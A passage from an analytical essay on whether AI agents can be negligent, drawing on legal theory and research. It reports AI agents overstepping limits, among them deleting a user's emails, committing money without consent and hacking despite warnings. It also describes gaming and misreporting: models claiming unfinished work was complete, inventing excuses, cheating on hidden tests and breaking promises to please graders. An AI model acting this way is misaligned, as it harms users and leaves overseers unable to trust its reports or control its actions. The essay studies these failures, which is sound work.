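It also matters what counts as part of the agent. If a separate program writes the summary, the omission is not the agent's own. But the same language model may write it, which would make the agent like a secretary who carelessly leaves her employer's veto out of her own notes. Perrier draws on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's theory of extended cognition, which treats a notebook that someone constantly relies on as part of his mind. On that theory, the summary is part of the agent's memory, so the agent itself forgot. FitzPatrick would probably still excuse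 it, since he doesn't blame people when their memory simply fails.

In another case, described in *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship without checking with Heyneman. He couldn't afford it and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent could presumably have waited until morning to ask him. If it didn't ask because waiting would have delayed the task, it resembles FitzPatrick's driver who knows he should check his mirror but doesn't bother. The published facts don't show that this was the reason, and the next section considers why agents skip checks.

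False beliefs are a separate case. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Training had made the model good at producing text that looked like legal citations, whether or not the cases existed. A model with no way to look up cases is like a person with a vivid false memory, and its mistake seems to be a malfunction, although it could perhaps have expressed some doubt. An agent that can search a legal database but doesn't is more like FitzPatrick's parents who never learn that pillows are dangerous in a crib, because it could easily have found out.

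Sometimes a model takes account of a warning and goes ahead anyway. Claude Mythos 5 did something like this in the reruns of its hacking exercise, when it acknowledged possible harm but acted much as before. If it understood what it was acknowledging, it was reckless, not negligent. Yue's agent might also have been reckless, but only if it had read her commands to stop before it deleted more emails.

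| Failure | Case | Closest human failing | Malfunction or carelessness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction lost from a long context | Yue's inbox | Memory lapse | Malfunction if a separate program removed it; closer to carelessness if it was still there |
| Check skipped to finish sooner | The Davos sponsorship, if that was why the agent didn't ask | Thoughtlessness | Carelessness |
| False belief from training | The invented court cases | Ignorance | Malfunction if the model couldn't check; closer to carelessness if it could |
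| Warning read and overridden | Claude Mythos 5's hacking | Recklessness | Neither, if the model understood the warning |

### How to judge conduct without finding a mind

Courts have to decide cases involving AI before philosophers agree on whether machines have minds, and several legal scholars have proposed ways to do so. Ayres and Balkin describe AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions. The lack of intentions is a problem wherever the law requires a particular state of mind. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a politician, it may have no such state of mind, and the company could escape liability for that reason alone.

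Ayres and Balkin suggest that courts should either treat the program as if it intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or judge its conduct by what would be reasonable, regardless of its internal state. They argue that the law considers a person's state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. People who feared punishment for every honest mistake would say less, but a program has no liberty to lose and doesn't hold back out of fear.

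Ayres and Balkin also reject the comparison between a chatbot and a negligent journalist, because we expect journalists to investigate before they publish and language models "do not work this way". They compare the chatbot to a defectively designed product instead. That was a reasonable description of most chatbots in 2024. Agents now search for sources and compare them before they write, so an agent's failure to check can look much more like a journalist's, though it can also be a design defect.

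Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, a well-designed agent describes any high-risk action and gets the user's confirmation before taking it. It also shows how certain it is and where its information comes from, checks periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goals, and keeps a record that nobody can secretly alter. Yue's agent would fail this standard because it deleted emails without confirmation. An ordinary program that blocked every deletion until she clicked a button would have kept working no matter how badly the model's summary went wrong.

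Despite its name, the standard is mainly about developers. Yao thinks courts should read the log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised, because looking for intentions inside a neural network would be futile. A thoroughly reckless model could meet the standard if its developer had surrounded it with good enough controls.

Mukherjee and Chang use features of the AI system as evidence about people. The goals that developers gave it stand in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes stands in for foresight, and its safeguards stand in for care. A drug company can't call a side effect unforeseeable if its own trials predicted it. Similarly, a developer can't claim that nobody could have known a conversation might cause serious distress if the logs show that the system predicted it. The system's estimates could also supply the probability and loss in the Hand formula.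 Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable" legal fiction because courts look through the machine to the human choices behind it.

In an ordinary judgment of negligence, foresight counts against the person who had it. A driver whose diary shows that he foresaw the crash, for example, was reckless. When an AI system's log shows that it foresaw a harm, Mukherjee and Chang instead count the foresight against the developer, who may never have read the log. They may be right about who should pay, but they don't tell us whether the system itself was careless.

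In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay consider when courts should treat a machine's conduct as intentional. They list five factors: how much initiative the system takes, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky its setting is. In one experiment, they put agents through a series of failures fifty times and found that the agents never drifted from their goals, even when they gave up.

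Yao describes a case from February 2026 that would score highly on some of these factors. A software maintainer rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had given it wide freedom to write code and blog, and hadn't reviewed the post. It would be odd to call the agent's attack negligence, because the agent chose the target and the method and was responding to an obstacle.

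Initiative and persistence are evidence of purpose in people too, but opacity and a risky setting are not. Courts have good reason to be strict with a company whose chatbot talks to children, but the chatbot's mistakes are no more deliberate because its users are children. Gervais and Nay can accept this, because they separate how to assign legal consequences from what the machine is. They explicitly deny that having enough "structured purposiveness" to meet their test makes a system a candidate for blame. They compare AI systems to animals, whose purposeful behaviour has generally led lawmakers to put the risk on owners and keepers.

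These proposals help set a standard and decide whether conduct fell below it. They aren't meant to show that the failure was the machine's own, so someone could accept all of them and still think that no machine has ever been negligent.

### Does the fault always lie with people?

Many would accept this conclusion because they think any negligence must belong to whoever built the machine or put it to work. David Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) describes present machines as instruments of people and companies who can be held responsible for them, though it allows that fully autonomous machines may be different. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject the idea that AI systems are "mere tools", but they too think liability must fall on people or companies, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). A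 California law, AB 316, stops defendants from escaping liability merely by saying that an AI system acted autonomously.

Humans are often at fault. Yue called her own part in the deletions a "rookie mistake". The developers of an agent that forgets its instructions could have stored them separately from the summary, as *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, gives a more general reason to look for negligence by developers. AI companies may argue that they couldn't have foreseen a particular accident because their systems are opaque and unpredictable, but Abungu attributes these features to the companies' own choices, since they often prefer accuracy and efficiency to systems people can understand and predict. Abungu concludes that courts should treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents will sometimes injure people, even if nobody could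 have predicted exactly how.

This is a good answer to a company that tries to use its system's unpredictability as a defense. But it doesn't show that every failure involves a careless developer. A company might reasonably choose a less predictable system because it saves more lives. Abungu would still have courts examine the facts of each case to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. If the developer did, making it pay would be strict liability, or liability without fault. That may be good policy, but the accident could not then be traced to earlier negligence.

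Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human responsible for them. Companies, temples and rivers with legal personality have always had human officeholders whom a court can question and replace. The lack of such a person is a serious problem for enforcement, but it doesn't make the agent negligent, just as a missing owner doesn't make a runaway lorry negligent.

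Human fault also doesn't rule out fault in the machine. If a medical school trains a doctor badly and the doctor is then careless on the ward, both can be to blame. Someone might reply, with Hakli and Mäkelä, that the doctor can resist her training but a machine can't resist its design. But this mainly counts against holding the machine accountable.

One of Abungu's examples is an agent that schedules operations and wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, so that he dies. Suppose the developer tested the agent thoroughly, the hospital had a surgeon review its lists, and both did everything we could reasonably ask. Suppose also that the agent overlooked a test result that it nearly always uses. If it would have used the result had the record said "urgent", there is some case for calling it careless. But if a faulty connection cut off the last line of the record, which contained the result,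 the agent would have missed it whatever the record said, and so it malfunctioned.

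## Why do AI systems do careless work?

Whether an agent was careless or malfunctioned depends on why it failed, and the finished work rarely shows why. Suppose a charity asks an AI agent to check all 60 references in a report. The agent opens only 45 but writes that it has verified all 60.

### Four explanations of the same result

Perhaps the agent can't keep track of so many items and lost count. Perhaps it erred at random and would have opened all 60 on most other runs. It may have been seeking approval, if training taught it to write reports that look complete whether or not they are. Or it may have imitated a hurried assistant, including the reassuring last line, because it learned from human writing.

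| Explanation | What would probably change the result | What it would imply for blame |
|---|---|---|
| It could not do better | A more capable model, or fewer references at a time | None for the missed references, though perhaps some for claiming to have checked them |
| It erred at random | Running the job again | At most the mild blame that fits a slip |
| It was after approval | A grader who opens the references too | The closest to "it didn't care"; if it knew it had skipped 15, it lied |
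| It was playing a part | A different role or a different opening text | Depends on whether the model has any attitudes apart from the part |

A badly learned goal is easy to mistake for incompetence. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be bad at aiming, or it may aim perfectly but have learned to shoot people in hats because the soldiers in its training data all wore them. False answers from chatbots may have a similar cause. If training sometimes rewards a guess and never rewards "I don't know", a model will learn to guess even when it could have said it was unsure.

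It is also unclear whether the agent's random errors count as slips. When Clarke forgets the milk, we call it a slip because he really did intend to get it. To call the agent's failure a slip, we would need evidence that it normally tries to check every reference. Without that evidence, the failure is more like a chance event.

The last explanation is that the model is producing a careless character. An actor who plays a careless nurse isn't careless, but a real nurse who copied that performance on the ward would be, because patients depend on her. A language model may differ from both if its only attitudes are those of the character it is producing. In that case, the character's indifference might be the only attitude we could call the model's own. Anthropic tentatively explains Claude's false murder tip this way, suggesting that Claude was "only" producing example content when it sent the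 tip.

### One user's account of overselling

In April 2026, Redwood Research published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a detailed complaint about careless work by AI systems. The author had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often leaving them to work alone on long and very difficult tasks. When a large task had loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts out and then said it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially when it was hard to tell whether it had done them. In its reports, it listed at length what it had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or omitted what it hadn't.

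In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It added no points where users could interrupt, and it tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the author asked whether it had restructured the program, it said it hadn't. In another case, an AI ran a script to set up some new computers, got error messages showing that the script had failed, and said the job was done.

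Early stopping was hard to fix. The author gave the model a checklist and set up the software so that the model could stop only after stating that it had completed everything. Sometimes it made this statement with work still unfinished. When a second AI pointed out missing work, the model blamed time constraints that didn't exist.

The author calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that training caused it. On tasks that are hard to check, graders may reward work that only looks good as much as work that is good. The author attributes the models' conduct mostly to a jumble of habits that were rewarded in training, and doesn't think the models are plotting or sabotaging anything.

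This is one expert user's account, supplemented by reports from other users. It contains few counts and no controlled comparison. The author warns that the problems are probably more common on hard, unsupervised tasks than in ordinary use. Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some of these tasks, but the author doesn't know how widely that applies. The author also admits that it is often unclear how much a failure was due to the model being unable to do the work and how much to it aiming at something else.

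Some details help to choose between the explanations. If a model admits that work is missing as soon as someone asks, it was able to recognise the omission, which counts against one kind of inability. The admission doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, because a direct question may act as a reminder, as it would for the cook who has forgotten a friend's allergy. Such admissions aren't completely reliable either. The author once asked a model to look for issues in work that had none, and it kept asking where the issue was.

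Other details suggest that the systems were unable to do the work properly. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, and the author thinks this was mostly because it could take in five times as much text. Splitting the work into smaller tasks also helped. Both changes would help an overloaded agent, though they might also help one that had learned to stop before it ran out of room.

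The direction of the mistakes is better evidence that they aren't random. Random errors should sometimes make work look worse than it is, but the author almost never saw a model say that it might have done a poor job. Some of this may be selection bias, since users have little reason to complain when a model did more work than it reported.

The invented time constraints could support either of the remaining explanations. Excuses like these often satisfied AI reviewers, so training may have taught the model to use them. But people also say "I ran out of time" when they hand in unfinished work, and a model that learned from people may say it without having any deadline. The author also suspects that models pick up the tone of the text already in their context, so that sloppy work leads to more sloppy work. We would expect this from a system that continues a character.

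### Replies from inside the industry

The author was arguing partly against employees of AI companies, many of whom describe current models as well aligned. One employee praised the post but thought it should have acknowledged some good news. In this employee's view, current models don't work out how training rewards them and then act on it, don't pursue harmful goals across many settings, and don't undermine oversight. The employee also thought that models don't strategically cover up their mistakes, and that they generally admit them when asked.

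The author agreed about the admissions and mostly agreed about cover-ups, though with less confidence. The author was more doubtful about the first claim, because some OpenAI models seemed to have tried fairly hard to work out what their graders wanted. Another reader thought many of the complaints lay on the border between bad aims and limited ability. Elsewhere in the discussion, the author also placed today's sloppiness somewhere between the two.

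A reader also objected to the author's remark that a human colleague who behaved like this would seem "pathologically dishonest". They argued that if a hundred junior employees each made the same mistake once, their manager wouldn't call any of them pathological. This is a good reason not to judge a single run too harshly, because it usually has no memory of the others. But unlike the employees, the runs all come from one model, so a fault that keeps coming back is evidence about that model.

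The author gave a 70 per cent chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, at least on tasks that were similarly hard for the models of the time. Anthropic has released several newer models since then, so the examples are better evidence of how such failures happen than of how often they happen now.

### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

When a model keeps failing, it helps to know whether it keeps failing in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task many times. They divided the errors into two parts. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely its separate answers scatter around that average. With a suitable measure of distance, the two add up:

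error = bias² + variance

Error incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and close to 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered.

Suppose we ask a model the same four-option question ten times, and the right answer is A. We write each reply as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If the model answers A four times and B six times, its average reply is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The squared bias is the squared distance between this average and the right answer, which is (1 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.72. The variance is the average squared distance between each reply and the average reply. That squared distance is 0.72 for an A reply and 0.32 for a B reply, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.48. The total error is 0.72 + 0.48 = 1.2, and variance makes up 40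 per cent of it.

| Ten replies (A is right) | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

The models in the middle two rows are right equally often, but only one tends to repeat the same mistake. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different measure of distance, based on logarithms of probabilities, and found similar patterns with this one.

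Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Across these tasks, a larger share of the errors came from variance (inconsistency between attempts at the same question) when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

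Harder questions take longer, which might have explained the result, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Errors in the longer half were clearly more scattered, although accuracy was about the same. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made less scattered errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were equally scattered or slightly more so.

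Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about the work, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### What scattered errors say about care

"Incoherence" was a confusing word because, as the last row of the table shows, a model that is right nine times out of ten counts as far more incoherent than one that is always wrong. A critic who writes as RobertM objected to this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM argued that a very capable model might make few errors, nearly all from variance, and that this would give no reassurance about whether it would pursue harmful goals. RobertM also pointed out that larger models became more coherent or stayed the same in most of the experiments.

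The researchers accepted, in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that the word had misled people. They revised the blog post, which one of them admitted writing hastily, but stood by their results. In two of their three main comparisons, more capable systems had more incoherent errors, though one of those two was a survey of people's opinions. They considered the finding about longer reasoning extremely robust.

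*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges that paper's interpretation of the finding that answers vary more after longer reasoning. Perhaps a short chain of plausible reasoning can support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long chain can support any of them. The extra variation would then come from the question, whichever model was answering.

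RobertM's most useful objection for judging blame is that bias, or consistent error, doesn't show that a model has a rival goal. In one experiment, small models learned to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. The smallest made consistent errors because they couldn't follow the method, and this counted as bias even though they had no rival goal. Similarly, an agent that always misses scanned references because it can't read them would have the same bias as one that always skips them because nobody will check.

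Inconsistent mistakes don't rule out carelessness either. A bored proofreader misses different errors on each reading, and a student who hasn't read the novel bluffs differently in every essay, but the cause is the same each time. So if the reference-checking agent skipped a different 15 references on each run, we couldn't conclude that it was trying its best.

The study also covers different work from the Redwood post. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with clear targets, such as correct answers and software tests, and they believed training for those tasks had rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that bias could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing, as the Redwood author suspects it does for work that is hard to check. They did the research in summer 2025, on models released earlier that year, so their results may not hold for the much more capable systems that companies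 have released since.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Suppose now that the agent does open all 60 references. It may be concerned about accuracy, or it may expect someone to grade it on accuracy. These motives lead to the same conduct as long as the grader rewards what the charity wants. Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI therefore set out to make the two conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, proceeded as follows:

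1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which a model's grader rewards one thing and its users or developers want the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The documents described users as disagreeing with the grader's preference. Otherwise, a model might have assumed that users shared the preference and followed it for their sake. The researchers used training instead of telling the model about the preferences because a capable model might disbelieve such a statement or take it for a test.

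They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They first tested trivial matters of style, such as whether code should have single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The versions' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leaders.

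The researchers then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. One of two copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
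|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports for regulators. The late version's honesty evidently depended heavily on what it thought its grader wanted. The model resembles a pharmacist who checks every label for fear of losing his licence, and who might stop checking if nobody could take it away.

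The researchers tested the method on models whose leanings they already knew. Redwood Research had trained two models to cheat on programming tests. On one style preference, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The method also mostly identified whom a model had learned to please. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training hadn't fully worked.

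### From siding with the grader to a motive

These results are the best evidence so far that training can make a model seek approval, but they do not yet show that a model wants approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval as an end or uses it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to itself. This difference matters on the desire account of caring, because a model that pleased its grader only so that it could go on helping patients would have an intrinsic desire for something good. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself.

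The late version may also have been playing the part of a model that knows it is being trained. To reduce the risk of imitation, the researchers used documents that described what graders and developers wanted but never showed AI systems obeying them. Both versions of o3 read the same documents, so the documents alone can't explain why the later one changed more. But the later version might have become better at playing the part.

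The experiment has other limits. All four versions came from a single training run, and none had the safety training that o3 received before its release. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises. Breaking a promise is a different failing from forgetting to check something, and the late version sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was about to deceive the supervisor, which is closer to intention than to negligence. The results therefore support the third explanation better for the agent's false report than for its failure to open 15 references.

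Evidence about newer models is less direct. According to Højmark and colleagues, the independent evaluator METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, hid code in its submissions to reveal the contents of a secret set of tests. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested in the same way. Højmark and colleagues also describe Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. Anthropic found that such unspoken reasoning became more common in Claude Fable 5 during training, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This last result suggests that thoughts about the grader had some influence on the model's work, although a system can think about its grader without trying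 to please it.

### Which explanations can we now separate?

When a task has a clear right answer, researchers can run it many times and tell fairly well whether a model's failures are due to chance or a consistent tendency. They can also often detect an ability that the model didn't use, for example when it lists the missing work as soon as someone asks. It is harder to show that the model could have kept up the effort through a long task without such a reminder.

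Approval-seeking and concern for quality can be separated in principle. Højmark and colleagues separated them by retraining copies of a model, which the charity could not do with an agent it rents. The charity could tell the agent that someone will open every reference. If the agent then checked all 60, it might be doing so because it wants approval or because it has finally understood what the charity needs.

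Role-playing is the hardest explanation to test, because a model that seeks approval and a model that imitates an employee who seeks approval may write exactly the same report. If the role came from the prompt, changing the prompt should change the behavior. But if training produced a character that appears whatever the prompt, it is unclear how imitating someone who seeks approval would differ from seeking it, and we might as well blame the model for what that character does.

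## What tests could show that a system cares, intended harm or was negligent?

The researchers who gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about their grader had to retrain the model. Most people who want to know whether an AI system was careless can't do that, but they can question the system, work out how much a check would have reduced the risk, or run the system again with one fact changed. Its developer may also be able to examine its internal workings. All these methods produce evidence, but a system can do well on any of them without having the attitude being tested for.

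### Asking about right and wrong

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Fifty years later, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, which a machine passes if judges can't tell its moral talk from a person's. Because a machine might fail this test by answering better than the person, they also proposed a comparative version. In that version, judges decide whose answers are more moral, and the machine has to do at least as well as the person.

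Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran simplified forms of both tests. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was wrong, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. In each pair, a student on an introductory philosophy course had written one passage and GPT-4 the other. Before the participants knew a computer was involved, they rated GPT-4's reasoning above the students' on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. Once they knew, they identified the computer's passages more often than chance. So GPT-4 passed the comparative test and failed the original one, possibly because its answers were too good. In a similar study, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, found that 230 participants preferred language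 models' moral assessments to people's, but were less likely to agree with a judgment they believed a machine had written.

Critics of the moral Turing test object that it rewards imitation. A machine can pass by deceiving the judge, or by reaching acceptable answers through bad reasoning. Matching a person may also be too low a standard for a machine that could do better. These critics prefer verification, in which engineers design the system's reasoning so that people can inspect it and rely on it to predict what the system will do. This is a sensible demand for a robot with written rules, but a language model is much harder to verify this way because nobody writes its reasoning in advance.

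The objection about imitation is strongest for tests of whether a system cares. The man who talked his elderly neighbour out of her savings could probably write an excellent paragraph on why fraud is wrong. The people judging a test are also easily impressed. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, for the impression of a mind that coherent or emotional language gives. They think this impression can be much stronger than the evidence for it, but not that it is always wrong.

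### Do the right considerations produce the answer?

In 2026 Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing language models' moral competence. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, explained the main distinction to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. A system performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations.

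The roadmap names three problems with such tests. One, the facsimile problem, is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning without doing any. Models have learned from nearly everything published about the standard dilemmas, so a correct answer to one of them may be little more than recall. The roadmap's remedy is to write new questions that mislead a model if it relies on resemblance to familiar cases. One example is a complicated case of artificial insemination within a family. A model that condemned the arrangement merely because the description sounded like incest would be responding to the wording rather than to anything wrong with the arrangement.

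Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations bear on a case, and that which ones matter depends on the context. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Testers can therefore write one scenario and vary its morally relevant and irrelevant details. A competent model's answer should change when the surprise party is added or removed, but not when the day changes.

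Norms differ between cultures and professions, but the same model serves people all over the world. This problem is called moral pluralism. May and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve it, and suggest an international effort to write evaluations for particular cultures.

Models have done rather badly when researchers changed things that shouldn't matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026) tested four models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models had to decide who was to blame. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, about the same share as changed when the text was left alone. Retelling the same events from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent. When the researchers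 put the question in three different ways, a model gave the same verdict all three times in only 35.7 per cent of cases.

The last figure probably makes the models look worse than they were. One of the three ways of prompting left out the instructions, so the model gave free-form advice and a second model had to turn it into a verdict. Even human annotators chose the same label for only 66 per cent of a sample weighted towards ambiguous replies. But when the instructions asked for a verdict, and only their position or the order of verdict and explanation varied, agreement was still 67.6 per cent. Some sensitivity to point of view is reasonable, because we rightly trust a person's own account of a quarrel less than a bystander's, but it is harder to defend blaming someone different because the explanation comes before the verdict.

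Consistency in what a system says about ethics would show that it is competent, but not that it cares. A good con artist knows which considerations move decent people because his work depends on it. A loving father may contradict himself badly when he talks about ethics, so inconsistency isn't good evidence of indifference either.

### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

These tests are less useful for negligence, because the person who writes the scenario has usually already noticed what a negligent agent would miss. Nate, who reversed into a child, would have answered correctly if asked whether drivers may run children over. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Discerning What Matters* that too many existing tests of moral competence use ready-made scenarios that highlight the moral features, and too few check whether a model recognises that it needs more information.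 Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also want evaluations to examine more than the verdict.

Models know a great deal about what matters. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that an earlier evaluation scored them too low, partly because its open-ended questions didn't draw out everything the models could offer and its human-written marking guides missed some reasonable points. In the paper's like-for-like comparison, marking guides written by leading models covered 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in the human ones. But asking a model to list considerations reminds it to look for them, so the result doesn't show whether it would notice them unprompted. A nurse who describes the danger of similar vials perfectly in an exam may still pick up the wrong one that afternoon.

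A test of whether a system notices danger would have to avoid pointing the danger out. For example, researchers could ask an AI agent to order lunch for a school trip. The luggage list, which the agent needs for another part of the job, would include one child's adrenaline injector. The agent should work out that the child may have a serious allergy and ask about it before ordering.

An agent that asked about allergies on every trip could pass without noticing the injector, so the testers would also need trips with no injector on the luggage list. If an agent asks on 90 per cent of trips with an injector and 88 per cent of trips without one, the list has hardly any influence on whether it asks, though its routine is good and may be all that due care requires. An agent that asks on 80 per cent and 10 per cent respectively seems to have understood what the injector implies.

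If another agent never asks about the allergy, the testers could add a general reminder to read the lists for anything that affects the food. If it then asks, it had the ability and didn't use it, which we need to show for negligence. If it orders peanut noodles even after someone explains what the injector is for, it either can't make the connection or doesn't act on it, and we would need a different test to tell which.

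### How much would a check have helped?

Due care depends partly on how much difference a precaution makes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this into a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. For a given harm, they compare what the agent did with something else it could have done:

degree = (chance of harm from the act − chance of harm from the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

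If the alternative wouldn't have made the harm less likely, the degree is 0. If the alternative's cost is no higher than the act's, the degree is not discounted. The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse, and N must be larger than the cost of any available option. The investigator repeats the calculation for every alternative and keeps the highest result.

Suppose an agent sends a payment without checking the account number, which leaves a 0.10 chance that the money goes to the wrong person. A check would have cost 2 and cut the chance to 0.01. With N at 20, the degree is 0.09 × (20 − 2)/20, or 0.081. The table adds two other actions the agent could have taken.

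| Alternative | Chance of harm | Extra cost | Reduction in risk | Discount for cost | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the number | 0.01 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Ask a person to confirm | 0.001 | 8 | 0.099 | 0.6 | 0.059 |
| Abandon the task | 0 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The agent's degree of blameworthiness is 0.081, the figure for skipping the simple check, because that is the highest figure among its alternatives. If N were 200, cost would make little difference, and the highest figure would be about 0.095, for not asking a person. So the choice of N affects both how much blame the agent gets and what we blame it for. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that N should depend on the situation and admit that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective.

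The formula also has no separate term for the severity of the harm. The Hand formula multiplies probability by loss, but here a one-in-ten chance of breaking a vase gets the same 0.081 as a one-in-ten chance of killing someone, if the checks work equally well and cost the same. An investigator could use a larger N when lives are at stake, but that only removes cost as an excuse and can't raise the degree above the reduction in risk.

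An agent's degree of blameworthiness can be calculated from the probabilities it should have had, even if it didn't have them. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a lazy doctor doesn't read the literature that comes with a drug and honestly believes that the drug is safe. The literature contains a warning for patients with a certain heart condition, and one of them dies. The doctor's own probabilities would give him a degree of 0, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend using those he should have had. We can extend their proposal by calculating the payment agent's degree both ways and comparing the results.

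| The agent's own estimate of the risk without a check | The estimate it should have had | Degree on its own estimate | Degree on the proper estimate | Closest state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.081 | 0.081 | Recklessness |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.081 | Negligence |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | Blameless ignorance |

In every row, the agent and the investigator agree that the risk would be 0.01 with a check. The proper estimate is easier to find for a machine than for a doctor, because engineers can run the same task thousands of times and count the errors. Deciding what the agent should have known still requires a standard, and the answer depends on whether that standard is a competent professional or a reasonable machine. The agent's own estimate is harder to find, because a language model may never state one.

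The definition has odd results for groups. If each of many fishermen justifiably believes that the others will overfish, he can expect his own restraint to make almost no difference. His degree of blameworthiness is therefore very low, even though together they destroy the stock. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would assess the group as well, but leave open how to divide the blame. Companies that use several AI agents to review one another's work could face the same difficulty, because each agent may skip a check if it reasonably assumes that another will catch the mistake.

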